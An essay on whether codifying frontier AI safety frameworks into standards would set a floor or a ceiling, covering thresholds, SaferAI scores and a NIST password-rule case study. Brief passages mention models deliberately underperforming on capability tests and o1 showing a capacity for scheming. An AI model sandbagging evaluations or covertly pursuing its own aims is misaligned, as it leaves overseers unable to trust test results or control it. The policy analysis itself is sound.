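# Codifying frontier AI safety frameworks: floor or ceiling for safety practice

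## Developer frameworks and consensus standards

A developer framework, or frontier safety framework, is a document in which an AI company sets out which severe risks it tests its models for, at what point it adds safeguards, and who decides. Twelve companies have published one, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each company wrote its own framework and can change it. Several efforts are now under way to codify the practices in these documents, which means turning them into shared requirements in a standard, a code or a law.

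Whether codification helps depends on how companies respond to a shared minimum. The minimum may act as a floor, raising safety practice at companies that fall below it while leaving the rest free and still motivated to do more. Or it may become a ceiling if, in practice, no company does more than it requires.

### What a framework contains

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) sorts the contents of the twelve published frameworks into nine elements. All twelve companies describe safeguards on deployment, some kind of oversight, and a way of updating the document. Eleven describe how they protect model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could run elsewhere. Nine set capability thresholds, which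 are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Eight give conditions for halting development, and only seven commit to testing that does not underestimate what the model can do. Cohere's framework is largely about malware, insecure code and discriminatory output, while most of the others focus on biological weapons and automated cyberattacks.

Thresholds follow an if-then pattern. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), describes how its members, the large American developers, apply two thresholds in sequence. They first assess whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm if they released it without further safeguards. If it does, they assess whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough to release the model or continue training it.

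OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in 2026 shows the sequence at work. OpenAI's framework has two levels for cyber risk. A model at "High" significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and the company must have safeguards ready before release. A model at "Critical" opens a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and the safeguards must be there while the company is still developing it. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, approves the threat models behind these levels. (A threat model is a worked-out account of how someone could get from an AI system to a disaster.)

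According to Rediff's *New AI Models From Tech Giants Raise Safety Concerns* (2026), Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public benchmark for writing attacks on known software flaws. Since known flaws may appear in a model's training data, OpenAI also ran an internal evaluation designed to rule that out, in which Astra found two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI concluded that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and classified it as Critical. It delayed parts of the release by several weeks to build and test stronger protections, and initially limited the most advanced cyber features to vetted users.

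The weak point in this process is the step from test result to level. OpenAI defines "Critical" in words, so people at the company had to judge whether the results fitted the definition. xAI and Magic rely more on numerical benchmarks than most other developers do. Deciding whether the safeguards suffice also takes judgement. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but this wording does not commit the company to a review in every case.

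Companies also have to choose a baseline for judging how much more dangerous a model is. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, is clear and consistent, but the Frontier Model Forum doubts that a company can keep to it while rivals release models with weaker safeguards and no industry-wide standard exists. A moving baseline counts only the risk a model adds to existing risk, so many small increases can add up to a large one, which the Forum calls "risk creep". As of mid-2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each had a clause letting it reconsider safeguards if competitors lacked them, though OpenAI and Anthropic promised to stay more protective than the competitor in question. Such clauses make a careful company's practice depend at least partly on what less careful companies do.

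### Origin and spread

METR's *Published company policies* dates the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy to September 2023. OpenAI released a beta version of its Preparedness Framework later that year. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories promised to publish frameworks of this kind. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), they also promised to run red-teaming exercises (deliberate attempts to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model), to be open about what their models can and cannot do, and to build internal structures for security. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit.

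The promise was voluntary, and not every signatory kept it. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six of the twenty signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu, as having no framework. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The other twelve had full frameworks. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, still counted twelve developers in September 2026, but together they had published 43 different framework texts, so the growth has come almost entirely from revisions rather than new entrants. Quality also varies widely. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calculated that a company adopting every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%, triple the median.

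### How a consensus standard comes about

A consensus standard is a set of requirements or guidance that a standards body adopts under rules requiring broad agreement among participants. The best-known bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC, which issue most of their AI standards jointly. Their members are national bodies. In outline, someone proposes a topic, and the countries on the relevant committee vote on whether to take it up. A working group of experts, many of them employees of interested companies, writes a draft. The committee comments, the group redrafts, and the national bodies vote on the text. An ISO draft passes if two thirds of the committee's participating members vote in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

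Consensus here means that no important interest sustains opposition on a substantive issue, even if agreement is not unanimous. This gives a large participant some influence over the text but no formal veto.

An ISO standard usually takes about three years to go from proposal to publication. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) gives the review period as five years for ISO and three to twelve years for the IEC. By comparison, Anthropic published nine versions of its policy in the three years after September 2023.

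### How a voluntary document gains force

ISO standards are not binding in themselves, and much of the pressure to follow them comes from customers. A bank can require in its contracts that software suppliers hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, so that a supplier that loses the certificate loses the business. To get certified, a supplier hires a certification body, whose auditors check its practice against the standard, return each year, and repeat the full audit after three years. In some industries the state does the checking. Aviation software has to comply with the DO-178C standard, which requires developers to document and trace their work through the whole life of the program, and American and European regulators audit the result.

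Negligence law is a less obvious route. American courts consider industry custom and standards when deciding whether a company took reasonable care, but following them does not guarantee that the company avoids liability. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, base their argument on a 1932 case about a tugboat that lost its cargo. The tug had no working radio receiver, which was common at the time, but the court still found the owners in breach of their duty because a radio cost little compared with the cargo.

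Kierans and colleagues apply this to the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards institute NIST. In a companion document, NIST suggests that developers prepare a plan to halt a system whose risks are unacceptable. Many developers have not published such a plan, and Kierans and colleagues conclude that these developers may already be breaching a duty of care. A court might well disagree, because NIST tells companies to apply the framework as suits their needs and resources. Judges could rule on the question in the lawsuits over loss of control of AI systems that Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) mention in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*.

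Legislation can give standards legal weight directly by referring to them. Under the EU's AI Act, a company can show that it meets its duties by following an approved code of practice or a European harmonised standard, or by taking adequate measures of its own where no standard is available. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, refers to standards more loosely. The law firm Steptoe, in *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, advises developers to align their frameworks with global standards and industry best practice, or expect to report publicly where they fall short. A state department also recommends updates to the law every year, based partly on international standards, so future standards could affect what the law requires.

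### Process, performance and prescriptive requirements

A process requirement specifies the steps an organisation must follow. A performance requirement specifies a result but not how to achieve it, and a prescriptive requirement specifies the method. OpenAI's November 2026 rules for its own models contain one of each, and a standard could too.

OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. A process rule like this still applies after almost any change in technology, and an auditor can easily check compliance, but a company can also satisfy it with a careless review.

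The performance rule covers how quickly workloads must stop. OpenAI has a mechanism that halts the output of research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Engineers could replace the mechanism and still comply, provided the new one met the time limit. Someone still has to determine whether 35 seconds is fast enough, and the answer may change as models get faster.

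The prescriptive rule bars live internet access during frontier training runs. It is the easiest to verify and the most likely to become outdated. OpenAI bases it on the current state of alignment research, internet security and its own monitoring, and if those changed, the rule could remain in force after the reason for it was gone.

### Where frameworks and standards match and differ

General risk-management standards consist almost entirely of process. In a 2025 memo, Ziosi and colleagues, a group led from Oxford, compared them stage by stage with that year's versions of five of the more established developer frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. The comparison mainly used ISO 31000, which covers risk in any organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts it to AI. The memo left out management-system standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which cover how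 an organisation sets goals, assigns duties, checks itself and improves, but do not specify the results it must achieve.

| Stage | Developer frameworks | Risk-management standards |
|---|---|---|
| Setting criteria | Capability thresholds, mostly in words, separate for each risk | Criteria that combine the likelihood of harm with its severity |
| Identifying risks | A list the company fixes in advance | A procedure for finding risks, including unfamiliar ones |
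| Analysing risks | Chiefly tests of the model; early signs trigger deeper tests | Several techniques together, ending in an estimate of the risk |
| Evaluating risks | Compare ability with threshold, then release, restrict or stop | Compare risk with criteria, before and after safeguards |
| Treating risks | Safeguards specific to AI, such as misuse filters and staged release | A justified plan, then a check on the risk that remains |

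Developer frameworks and consensus standards have a similar overall structure. Both put named people in charge and provide for revision, but few frameworks address whether those people get enough staff and money, which the standards require. The word "evaluation" causes confusion because the two use it differently. In the standards, "risk evaluation" means comparing an estimated risk with the criteria for accepting it, while AI companies use "evaluation" to mean a test of a model, which belongs to the stage before risk evaluation.

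The most serious difference between aviation standards and frontier AI safety frameworks is in their criteria. Aviation standards require fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Capability thresholds have no equivalent number. They describe what a model can do, and the frameworks rarely connect that to how likely a disaster is or how many people it would hurt. It is also unclear whether the top level for biology represents the same amount of risk as the top level for cyberattacks. Anthropic gave one of the more explicit rationales, a loose analogy with the US safety levels for handling dangerous pathogens.

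The standards have gaps too. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 do not explicitly cover the reporting of serious incidents, and risk-management standards rarely include external stress-testing or early warning signs that trigger deeper tests. Some developer frameworks include all three. The standards are also abstract and were written for systems built for one purpose, whereas a general-purpose model has no single intended use.

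Ziosi and colleagues want to combine the two, taking the structure from the standards and the AI-specific content from the frameworks. It is less clear how much of that is possible now. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sorts the field's unsolved problems into those where experts agree on what to do but companies have not done it, those where emerging AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where there is no scientific consensus. A standards committee can readily help with the first type, but for the last it would have to choose an answer before the evidence is available.

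### The two predictions

Supporters of codification expect it to set a floor for safety practice. In their view, a shared standard would require more of companies well behind their leading peers and leave the leaders free to go further. They also expect its requirements to rise as knowledge improves, without later being weakened.

Critics expect codified frameworks to act as a ceiling on safety practice. They argue that a standard written now would lock in immature, minimal commitments, because audits, contracts or laws would come to depend on its requirements and keep them in place after the evidence no longer supported them. Companies would also have little reason to do more than conform, since outsiders would treat a certificate or public claim of conformity as proof of safety.

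## The arguments for and against codifying now

In 2022, the year before any company published a framework, O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that people worried about advanced AI should help write technical standards for it. They reasoned from how regulation often develops in the United States, where safety experts in an industry settle informally on good practice, a private standards body turns some of it into a standard, and lawmakers refer to that standard instead of drafting technical rules themselves. If AI regulation develops the same way, standards will shape it whether or not safety researchers help write them. They listed several drawbacks of this process and did not claim that it is the best way to regulate a technology.

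### How a standard could raise practice

The simplest argument for a floor is that a standard makes good practice easier to copy. Each developer describes its safeguards in its own terms, so a smaller company that wants similar ones has to work out the details. A standard gives it a precise text to follow, and auditors and consultants who know the text can apply it at one company after another. O'Keefe and colleagues also see a legal advantage. Rivals that agree on how to build their products risk breaking antitrust law, but American law gives some protection to genuine standard-setting, so companies can work together on safety with less risk.

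A commenter on their post (probably Peter Cihon, whose 2019 report on AI standards it cites) agreed that standards raise the floor but thought they had trouble influencing the leading companies. Standards usually spread the leaders' practices to everyone else, so there is nothing to spread if the leaders don't know how to make a very capable system safe. The commenter did not think this was insurmountable and suggested a new standards body that would draw on people concerned with the problem.

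It is not obvious who the leaders are, though. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the SaferAI assessment that produced the 54% figure, counts five companies as leading in model capabilities: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. On 16 of its 65 criteria, another company has the best score. Amazon describes its security measures in the most detail, including the encryption standards it uses, and NVIDIA commits to regular safety drills. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all score below the median on governance. A shared standard could therefore require something new even of the companies with the strongest models. The study also raises the possibility that companies without frontier models make ambitious promises more readily because they face less pressure to carry them out.

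A standard could also reduce the competitive disadvantage of being cautious. Suppose a safeguard delays a release by two months. A company that adopts it alone loses two months of sales to its rivals, which wouldn't happen if they all had to adopt it. The clauses that let developers reconsider safeguards when a competitor lacks them suggest that companies worry about this. Meta built the comparison with competitors into its threshold, which a model reaches only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Meta's model may therefore no longer meet the threshold once a rival has released an equally dangerous one.

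The argument works only if the standard covers the rivals that matter. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published frameworks when SaferAI did its assessment, and they could ignore a voluntary standard too. If they did, the standard might slow the careful companies without changing the others.

Supporters also want claims that outsiders can check. Pistillo (2025), of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, argues in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* that capability thresholds are too vague for this. OpenAI's first framework, for example, referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons of mass destruction, and two observers with the same test results could reasonably disagree about whether a model provided it. Pistillo proposes breaking each dangerous ability down into "precursory capabilities", smaller skills that a model must have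 before it can have the larger one. If developers referred to the same list in their frameworks, outsiders could compare companies and see when a model was getting closer to a dangerous ability. He suggests that the Frontier Model Forum start the list and that a standards body such as ISO or NIST finish it.

Finally, a common text would give courts and regulators something firmer than each company's own promises. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, had hinted by 2022 that following independent standards could help a company show that it complied with the law. Under SB 53, California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework. A company therefore takes on more legal risk the more it promises, which gives it a reason to promise little. If the law enforced a shared minimum instead, a company could not reduce its exposure below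 that minimum by writing a weaker document.

Some developers have already weakened their safety frameworks. SaferAI compared successive versions from two companies in 2025. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI research "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the rates of 2020 to 2024, but the next version mentioned only "historical rates". xAI changed "would" to "may" in several commitments and dropped capability thresholds that had been in its February draft. Its Grok 4 model, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber abilities. The companies' internal practices may not have changed, and some of the edits may have corrected earlier mistakes. But neither company clearly justified the changes, and neither could have changed a consensus standard on its own.

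### How a standard could become a ceiling

The critics have less in common than the supporters do. Some think the frameworks are too weak to codify, while others think codified rules would be too rigid.

One worry is that company employees will write existing practice into the text. They are heavily represented in standards bodies, as O'Keefe and colleagues concede, and they can most easily agree on what their employers already do. If only one developer meets a proposed requirement, all the others have a reason to object. Standards bodies do have rules meant to balance the interests on a committee, and government and academic members can push for stricter requirements, but only if they take part. O'Keefe and colleagues urged AI safety researchers to consider joining these committees, but added that the researchers' time is valuable and that they should not give it up lightly.

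Companies may also do no more than the codified rules require. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, make a similar complaint about OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023. They call it "more of a ceiling" because they read it as describing the most caution the public could expect. Under the framework, OpenAI could continue developing models it rated "high" risk even after safeguards. At the "critical" level, it could still do work it considered safety-enhancing, and Collman and colleagues doubt that this limit ruled out much. OpenAI replaced the document in April 2025.

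This was one company's own document with no standard behind it, so a written commitment can apparently become a ceiling without codification. Codification could still make the problem worse if outsiders gave companies no credit for doing more than the minimum. The usual reply is that companies also compete for staff and reputation, and public ratings can reward those that go beyond the minimum. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question, better answered by looking at how certified firms behave in other industries than by either side's reasoning.

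Revision is also slow. Anthropic made this argument in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), where it opposed rigid government-imposed standards, saying that evaluation methods go out of date within months. Pistillo favours standards, but he gives an example that supports this argument. When OpenAI published its first framework, GPT-4 was the latest model available to the public. The framework did not cover scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers do not share. About a year later, tests of OpenAI's o1 model pointed to a capacity for scheming. At ISO's usual pace, a committee that began codifying that framework in early 2024 would publish in early 2027.

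Supporters have two replies to this. O'Keefe and colleagues note that standards bodies can revise a text faster than legislators can. They would like a specialised body that can start and update standards very rapidly, but estimate that building one would take several years. Pistillo would combine the standard list of skills with safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer would write a new safety case at each milestone and change its safeguards and framework in response. The company's reasoning could then stay current even if the list fell somewhat behind, but only if somebody outside the company reads the safety cases critically.

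Critics also fear that a certificate would end that kind of outside scrutiny. In its 2025 policy, for example, Anthropic promised a third-party review roughly once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A company could pass such a review with safeguards that do not work, and a customer who saw only the result could not tell. O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated this problem. They want each standard to come with an estimate of how much it reduces the worst risks, and they want to forbid companies from inferring that a system is safe because they have met every requirement. The ban would be easy to write into a standard, but the estimate would be much harder because no developer has yet shown that its safeguards keep risk below a stated level.

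Leaving the frameworks uncertified does not guarantee scrutiny either. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although it had committed to sharing its evaluation results. Outsiders could see that omission, but without independent audits they would probably not notice if a company skipped an internal test.

### Whether there is anything ready to codify

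Collman and colleagues raise the more fundamental objection that all five frameworks they reviewed (those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) lack things that mature industries treat as basic. Their essay appeared in a series hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researches the dangers of advanced AI, though the views are their own.

Collman and colleagues mainly object that the companies identify risks but never estimate the total risk. Developers do not estimate the chance that they have missed a danger, that a test fails to detect an ability, or that a safeguard fails. A test can show that a model has an ability, but a negative result does not show that the model lacks it, because users may later find better ways to draw it out or the model may have deliberately underperformed. Collman and colleagues argue that the companies nevertheless treat test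 results as if they showed the most a model can do.

They contrast this with the petroleum industry, which often separates hazards a company has formally documented from those it has not. Managers must either explicitly accept a documented hazard or have a plan to reduce it, and companies investigate near misses to identify and document more hazards. NASA frequently publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure, along with the level of risk at which it would stop.

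Collman and colleagues accept that any such number for AI would be a guess, but argue that a published guess is still better than an unstated assumption that the remaining risk is acceptable, because others can criticise it and the company can improve it. This is convincing as advice to a company, but less so as a requirement in a standard, since an auditor can hardly check whether the number is right, only that the company has written one down.

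Their objection is strongest against a standard that copies current practice. It is weaker against codification in general, because the industries they cite as models are heavily codified. But Collman and colleagues also doubt that AI companies could develop adequate safeguards against a misaligned superintelligence, so even a much stricter standard would not satisfy them.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) takes a middle position on timing. It argues that governments should start by requiring companies to follow broad principles, supervise closely how they do so, and move towards specific rules over time. A principle such as keeping risk to an acceptable level does not go out of date when a new model appears. But a regulator needs enough expertise to judge whether a company has followed it, so the paper recommends that governments build up that expertise urgently.

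Holden Karnofsky, who helped to popularise if-then commitments, has written on both sides of the question. In 2024, Pistillo reports, he thought formal industry standards could get more emphasis within a couple of years. In February 2026 he defended Anthropic's third policy, which dropped the company's promise to pause on its own, and SaferAI cites him for the view that overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. If crossing a threshold automatically stops a product, the people assessing the model are under pressure to find that it has not crossed it. An outside assessor would feel less of that pressure, which is a reason to codify who does the assessing before codifying exactly where the thresholds lie.

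### Three possible standards from twelve frameworks

Much of the disagreement depends on which practices a standard would contain, and SaferAI's assessment can be used to put rough numbers on this. Its 65 criteria come from established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. A company gets 0% on a criterion its framework does not mention, 10% if the framework barely acknowledges it, 50% for a moderate treatment with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

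One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency. They published their reasons for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%.

A committee writing a standard from these twelve documents could take the lowest, median or best score on each criterion. Taking the lowest would include only what all twelve companies do. SaferAI calculated the figures for the best scores, and the figures for the lowest and median come from applying its weights to the scores it published.

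| Area | Lowest on each criterion | Median on each criterion | Best on each criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 2% | 12% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 2% | 14% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 1% | 16% | 54% |
| Governance | 1% | 13% | 75% |
| Overall | 2% | 14% | 54% |

A standard based on what all twelve companies do would require almost nothing. There are only ten criteria on which every company scores above zero, and on each of those at least one company scores just 10%. Developers would have to name some risks, describe some thresholds and safeguards in words, and have some procedure for deciding on a release. All twelve companies would comply already, so the standard could improve practice only at companies without a framework. Critics of consensus drafting have this kind of standard in mind.

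The median standard would still leave out a lot. The median score is zero on 23 of the 65 criteria, including those on internal audit, a board risk committee, and outside verification that safeguards are sufficient. The standard would score 14% overall, below the 18% median of the company totals, because companies do well on different criteria, and a criterion on which only a few do well has a low median.

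Even so, it would require the leading companies to change. OpenAI scores 10% on stating how secure a model must be at each level of capability, against a median of 50%. Anthropic scores zero on having a process to look for new kinds of risk after release, against a median of 10%. The commenter's doubt about influencing the leading companies therefore looks too strong, at least for written commitments.

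No company comes close to meeting a standard that combines the best practices of each. That standard would include Amazon's security measures, Meta's threat scenarios, OpenAI's methods for drawing out a model's hidden abilities, and Anthropic's fixed schedule for repeating tests. It would also include a management committee for risk and a yearly external audit, both taken from the Emirati company G42. Anthropic would have to raise its score by 20 percentage points to meet the standard, and Cohere by 46.

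A real committee would probably set a standard between the lowest and the median, unless members from outside the companies pushed it higher. How much they could gain depends on the subject. In governance, the best practices together score 75%, while the median is only 13%. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers and internal auditors, so AI companies could adopt them without waiting for new research. In risk analysis, even the best practices together score only 39%, and SaferAI suggests that the necessary methods may not exist yet. The case for codifying now is therefore much stronger for governance than for thresholds.

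### How fair the benchmark is

Even the best-of-each standard falls 46 points short of full marks, partly because of how SaferAI built the scale. Three of the assessors had helped write the risk-management proposal that the criteria come from, and they describe the result as an aspirational benchmark rather than something companies could achieve today. They chose the weights themselves. SaferAI had also contributed to G42's framework, which came third and has the best score on several criteria.

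Some criteria may be impossible to meet. For full marks on risk tolerance, a company would have to state the greatest risk it accepts as a probability multiplied by a severity. xAI gives a severity for misuse (more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage) and OpenAI gives a much higher one, but neither gives a probability. On nine criteria, no company scores above 10%. Several of these cover gaps that Collman and colleagues criticize, such as unknown risks and numerical limits. Leaving out all nine would raise the best-of-each score only to just over 60%, so impossible criteria explain only a small part of the shortfall.

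At least one of the nine is feasible. It requires a company to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. A company could promise this immediately, but all twelve score zero on it.

A bigger problem is that the assessors scored documents. A company with good internal practice therefore scores badly if its framework is short, and fine promises earn a high score even when the company does not keep them. The assessors also checked whether a framework contains a process without judging its quality, so a company can get credit for a threshold that is set far too high. Other raters, who look at more than the frameworks, rank companies differently. AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%, while SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead, at 21% against 20%. The percentages are therefore poor measures of how safe a company is, but they are more useful for comparing possible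 texts, including drafts of a standard.

The frameworks have changed since the assessment, which covered Anthropic's May 2025 policy. Anthropic's February 2026 version no longer contains the unilateral pause commitment that helped earn the company 50% on its policy for halting development. OpenAI, Meta and xAI also scored 50% on that criterion, so Anthropic's change alone would not change the best-of-each standard.

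## Password rules that outlived their evidence

Critics of codification fear that requirements written too early will outlive the evidence for them. The clearest case is probably NIST's 2004 password advice. Researchers undermined it within a few years and NIST reversed it in 2017, but in 2022 nearly half of 120 leading websites still required passwords to include particular types of character.

### What NIST recommended

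In December 2003 the White House budget office defined four levels of certainty about who is using a government service online. It asked NIST to work out which technologies met each level (NIST, 2004). Bill Burr, a manager at NIST, wrote an eight-page appendix on passwords for the resulting guideline, SP 800-63. NIST wrote the guideline for federal agencies, but anyone could use it.

The lightly corrected 2006 edition of *Electronic Authentication Guideline* (Burr, Dodson and Polk) started from a performance requirement. At the second level, an attacker who knew only a username had to have no more than a 1 in 16,384 (2^14) chance of guessing the password by trying to log in over the password's lifetime. Agencies could choose how to meet this requirement.

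To apply the requirement, an agency had to estimate how hard its users' passwords were to guess. Burr and colleagues measured this in bits of entropy, where each extra bit doubles the work of guessing. Eight random keyboard characters have about 52 bits, but people do not choose passwords at random. Burr and colleagues therefore relied on experiments in which Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had asked people to guess the next letter of an English text. On this basis they gave a user's eight-character password 18 bits. They added six bits if the system had a composition rule requiring both capitals and non-alphabetic characters, and up to six more if it rejected passwords found in a dictionary of at least 50,000 common choices. With both rules in place, the estimate was 30 bits.

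Dividing 2^30 by 2^14 gives 2^16, so a system with such passwords could allow about 65,000 wrong guesses before a password expired. In the guideline's example, the system locks an account for a day after six wrong guesses and requires a new password every two years. An attacker gets 4,380 guesses in that time, well within the limit, and would need about thirty years to reach it. Without the six-bit bonus for the composition rule, the limit would be 1,024 guesses, which the attacker would reach in under six months.

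Burr and colleagues had little evidence for their password rules. They wrote that "we do not have much data on the passwords users choose", and that administrators who had such data were reluctant to share it. They called their method a very rough rule of thumb. They predicted that people would put the capital at the start and the symbol at the end, or replace an "s" with "$", but still thought composition rules would help a little.

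The appendix contains no rule that people must change their passwords every 90 days, although *Why Your ‘Strong’ Password Isn’t That Strong* (Reilly, 2017) and others attribute one to it. Its examples use changes every two or ten years, and a January 2004 NIST draft used two and five years. The guideline did not introduce regular password changes, which had been common in computer security since at least the mid-1980s, but it may have given them more authority.

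Burr, by then retired, told the Wall Street Journal in 2017 that "much of what I did I now regret". According to The Week's *The man responsible for most of your password headaches was wrong*, he had looked for empirical data, found none, and been under pressure to finish. He also complained, in an extract from the interview in Slashdot's *The Man Who Wrote the Password Rules Regrets Doing So*, that people forced to change a password go from "Pa55word!1" to "Pa55word!2".

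### What real passwords showed

In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010), Zhang, Monrose and Reiter tested whether a forced change shuts out an attacker who already has the old password. They obtained 51,141 passwords in scrambled form from 10,374 disused accounts at the University of North Carolina. The university required a new password every three months, with at least eight characters, including a letter, a digit and a symbol.

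Zhang and colleagues first had to recover the passwords, and they cracked 31,075 of them (61%), although all had to satisfy the composition rule. The rule clearly did not stop people from choosing passwords that a determined attacker could find. This does not show that the rule was useless, because the university had stored the passwords in a form that is quick to attack and there was no comparison group without the rule.

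The main experiment used 7,752 accounts with a suitable cracked password. The researchers took one old password from each account and tried to reach a later one through small edits, such as changing "tar!heel1" to "tar!heel2". Their program learned from four fifths of the accounts which edits to try first, and they tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had tested every account. An attacker who could check guesses on their own computer found the later password in 41% of accounts, in under three seconds on average. With a smaller set of edits, an attacker limited to the login page could break into 17% of accounts in fewer than five guesses on average.

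The 41% figure may be too high for the university as a whole, because the sample left out accounts in which Zhang and colleagues could not crack any password, and those users may have chosen their passwords more carefully. The attack also failed in the other 59%, so changing passwords did keep out some attackers. But the benefit was much smaller than administrators had assumed, and it required every user to invent four passwords a year.

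Zhang and colleagues also sorted the accounts into fifths by NIST's entropy estimate. Their most successful attack broke 54% of accounts in the lowest fifth and 22% in the next, but 40% to 44% in each of the three highest. They suggest that people who worked hard on one good password may be unwilling to invent another, though they did not test this.

Other research had similar findings. Half of the 139 respondents to a questionnaire by Adams and Sasse said they linked their passwords through a common element. Shay and colleagues found in 2014 that requiring more characters of a given type can make passwords less secure and harder to use. NIST eventually concluded from databases of leaked passwords that composition rules helped much less than it had thought.

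### NIST's reversal

When NIST revised the guideline in December 2011, fourteen months after Zhang and colleagues presented their results, it did not take this first opportunity to change its approach. In a mailing list post, *Password scheme design tool*, Morgan (2011) noted that the document had grown from 54 to 109 pages and still had a lot of material on password entropy.

According to the security research blog Bentham's Gaze, the complete rewrite came in June 2017 and was largely in line with guidance that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had published in 2015. NIST now told organisations that they "should not" impose composition rules or require periodic password changes. SpyCloud's *Understanding the Latest NIST Password Guidelines* lists both among the practices that NIST advises against. NIST kept the dictionary check and extended it to passwords exposed in earlier breaches.

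The 2025 revision changed "should not" to "shall not". In a standard, "should" marks a recommendation and "shall" a requirement, so an organisation that kept its old rules after 2017 could still claim to follow NIST, but now it can't. NIST has also dropped the entropy estimate, because the entropy of passwords people choose is hard to calculate, and now relies mainly on length. The second draft of the revision, quoted in Schneier's *NIST Recommends Some Common-Sense Password Rules*, required at least eight characters and recommended fifteen.

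### How long the old rules lasted

*Password policies of most top websites fail to follow best practices* (Lee, Sjöberg and Narayanan, 2022) examined 120 of the most popular English-language sites five years after the reversal. Fifty-four (45%) still required particular types of character, and only fifteen followed all the practices researchers recommend. Seventy-one sites accepted all 40 common passwords the team tried, according to Princeton University's summary of the study. The team's blog post, *Most top websites are not following best practices in their password policies*, adds that some sites misused strength meters, for example by favoring "Password123" over a random string.

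The 2004 guideline also included the dictionary check, which current evidence supports. It counted for as many bits there as the composition rule did for an eight-character password. Yet most of these sites did not check passwords against a list, so if they took their rules from NIST, they left out the better-supported part of its advice.

Alroomi and Li (2023) found a different pattern in a much larger survey, *Measuring Website Password Creation Policies At Scale*. They wrote software that inferred the rules of 20,119 sites in December 2021 by trying to open accounts with a series of test passwords. Only about 15% of the sites enforced rules on character types. The old rules were more common on popular sites. Among sampled sites in the top 10,000, 29% required a digit, compared with 18% of the whole sample.

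Alroomi and Li also compared the sites with published guidelines and found that 42.1% met the lowest level of NIST's 2004 guidance, 30.8% met its 2017 recommendations, and only 1.8% met its 2017 mandatory requirements. This is weak evidence for their conclusion that old guidance persists, because they cannot tell whether a site chose its rules with any guideline in mind, and a careless site can meet a lenient standard by accident. They also found 11,184 different combinations of rules, which suggests that the sites did not all copy one text. Many sites seem to have kept their software's default settings. The most common minimum length was five characters, and 85% of a sample of sites with that minimum used Shopify, whose default was five.

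### How copying produces lock-in

The usual explanation for why the rules survived is that organisations needed a password policy and had no expertise of their own, so they relied on NIST's guideline as an obvious authority. According to the Wall Street Journal, it became the standard reference for federal agencies, universities and large companies. People who write a policy or another standard tend to copy rules that fit in a sentence, such as "Use a capital, a digit and a symbol". A limit on the probability of a successful guess is harder to copy because it needs a calculation, and Burr's warnings about missing data didn't give them a rule to use.

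Once the rules were in other documents, NIST could no longer withdraw them. After NIST changed its mind, for example, the payment-card industry's security standard still had its own requirement to change passwords every 90 days. Germany's information-security office still recommended complexity rules in 2020. A company that had to satisfy several such documents could most easily do so by keeping the strictest rule among them.

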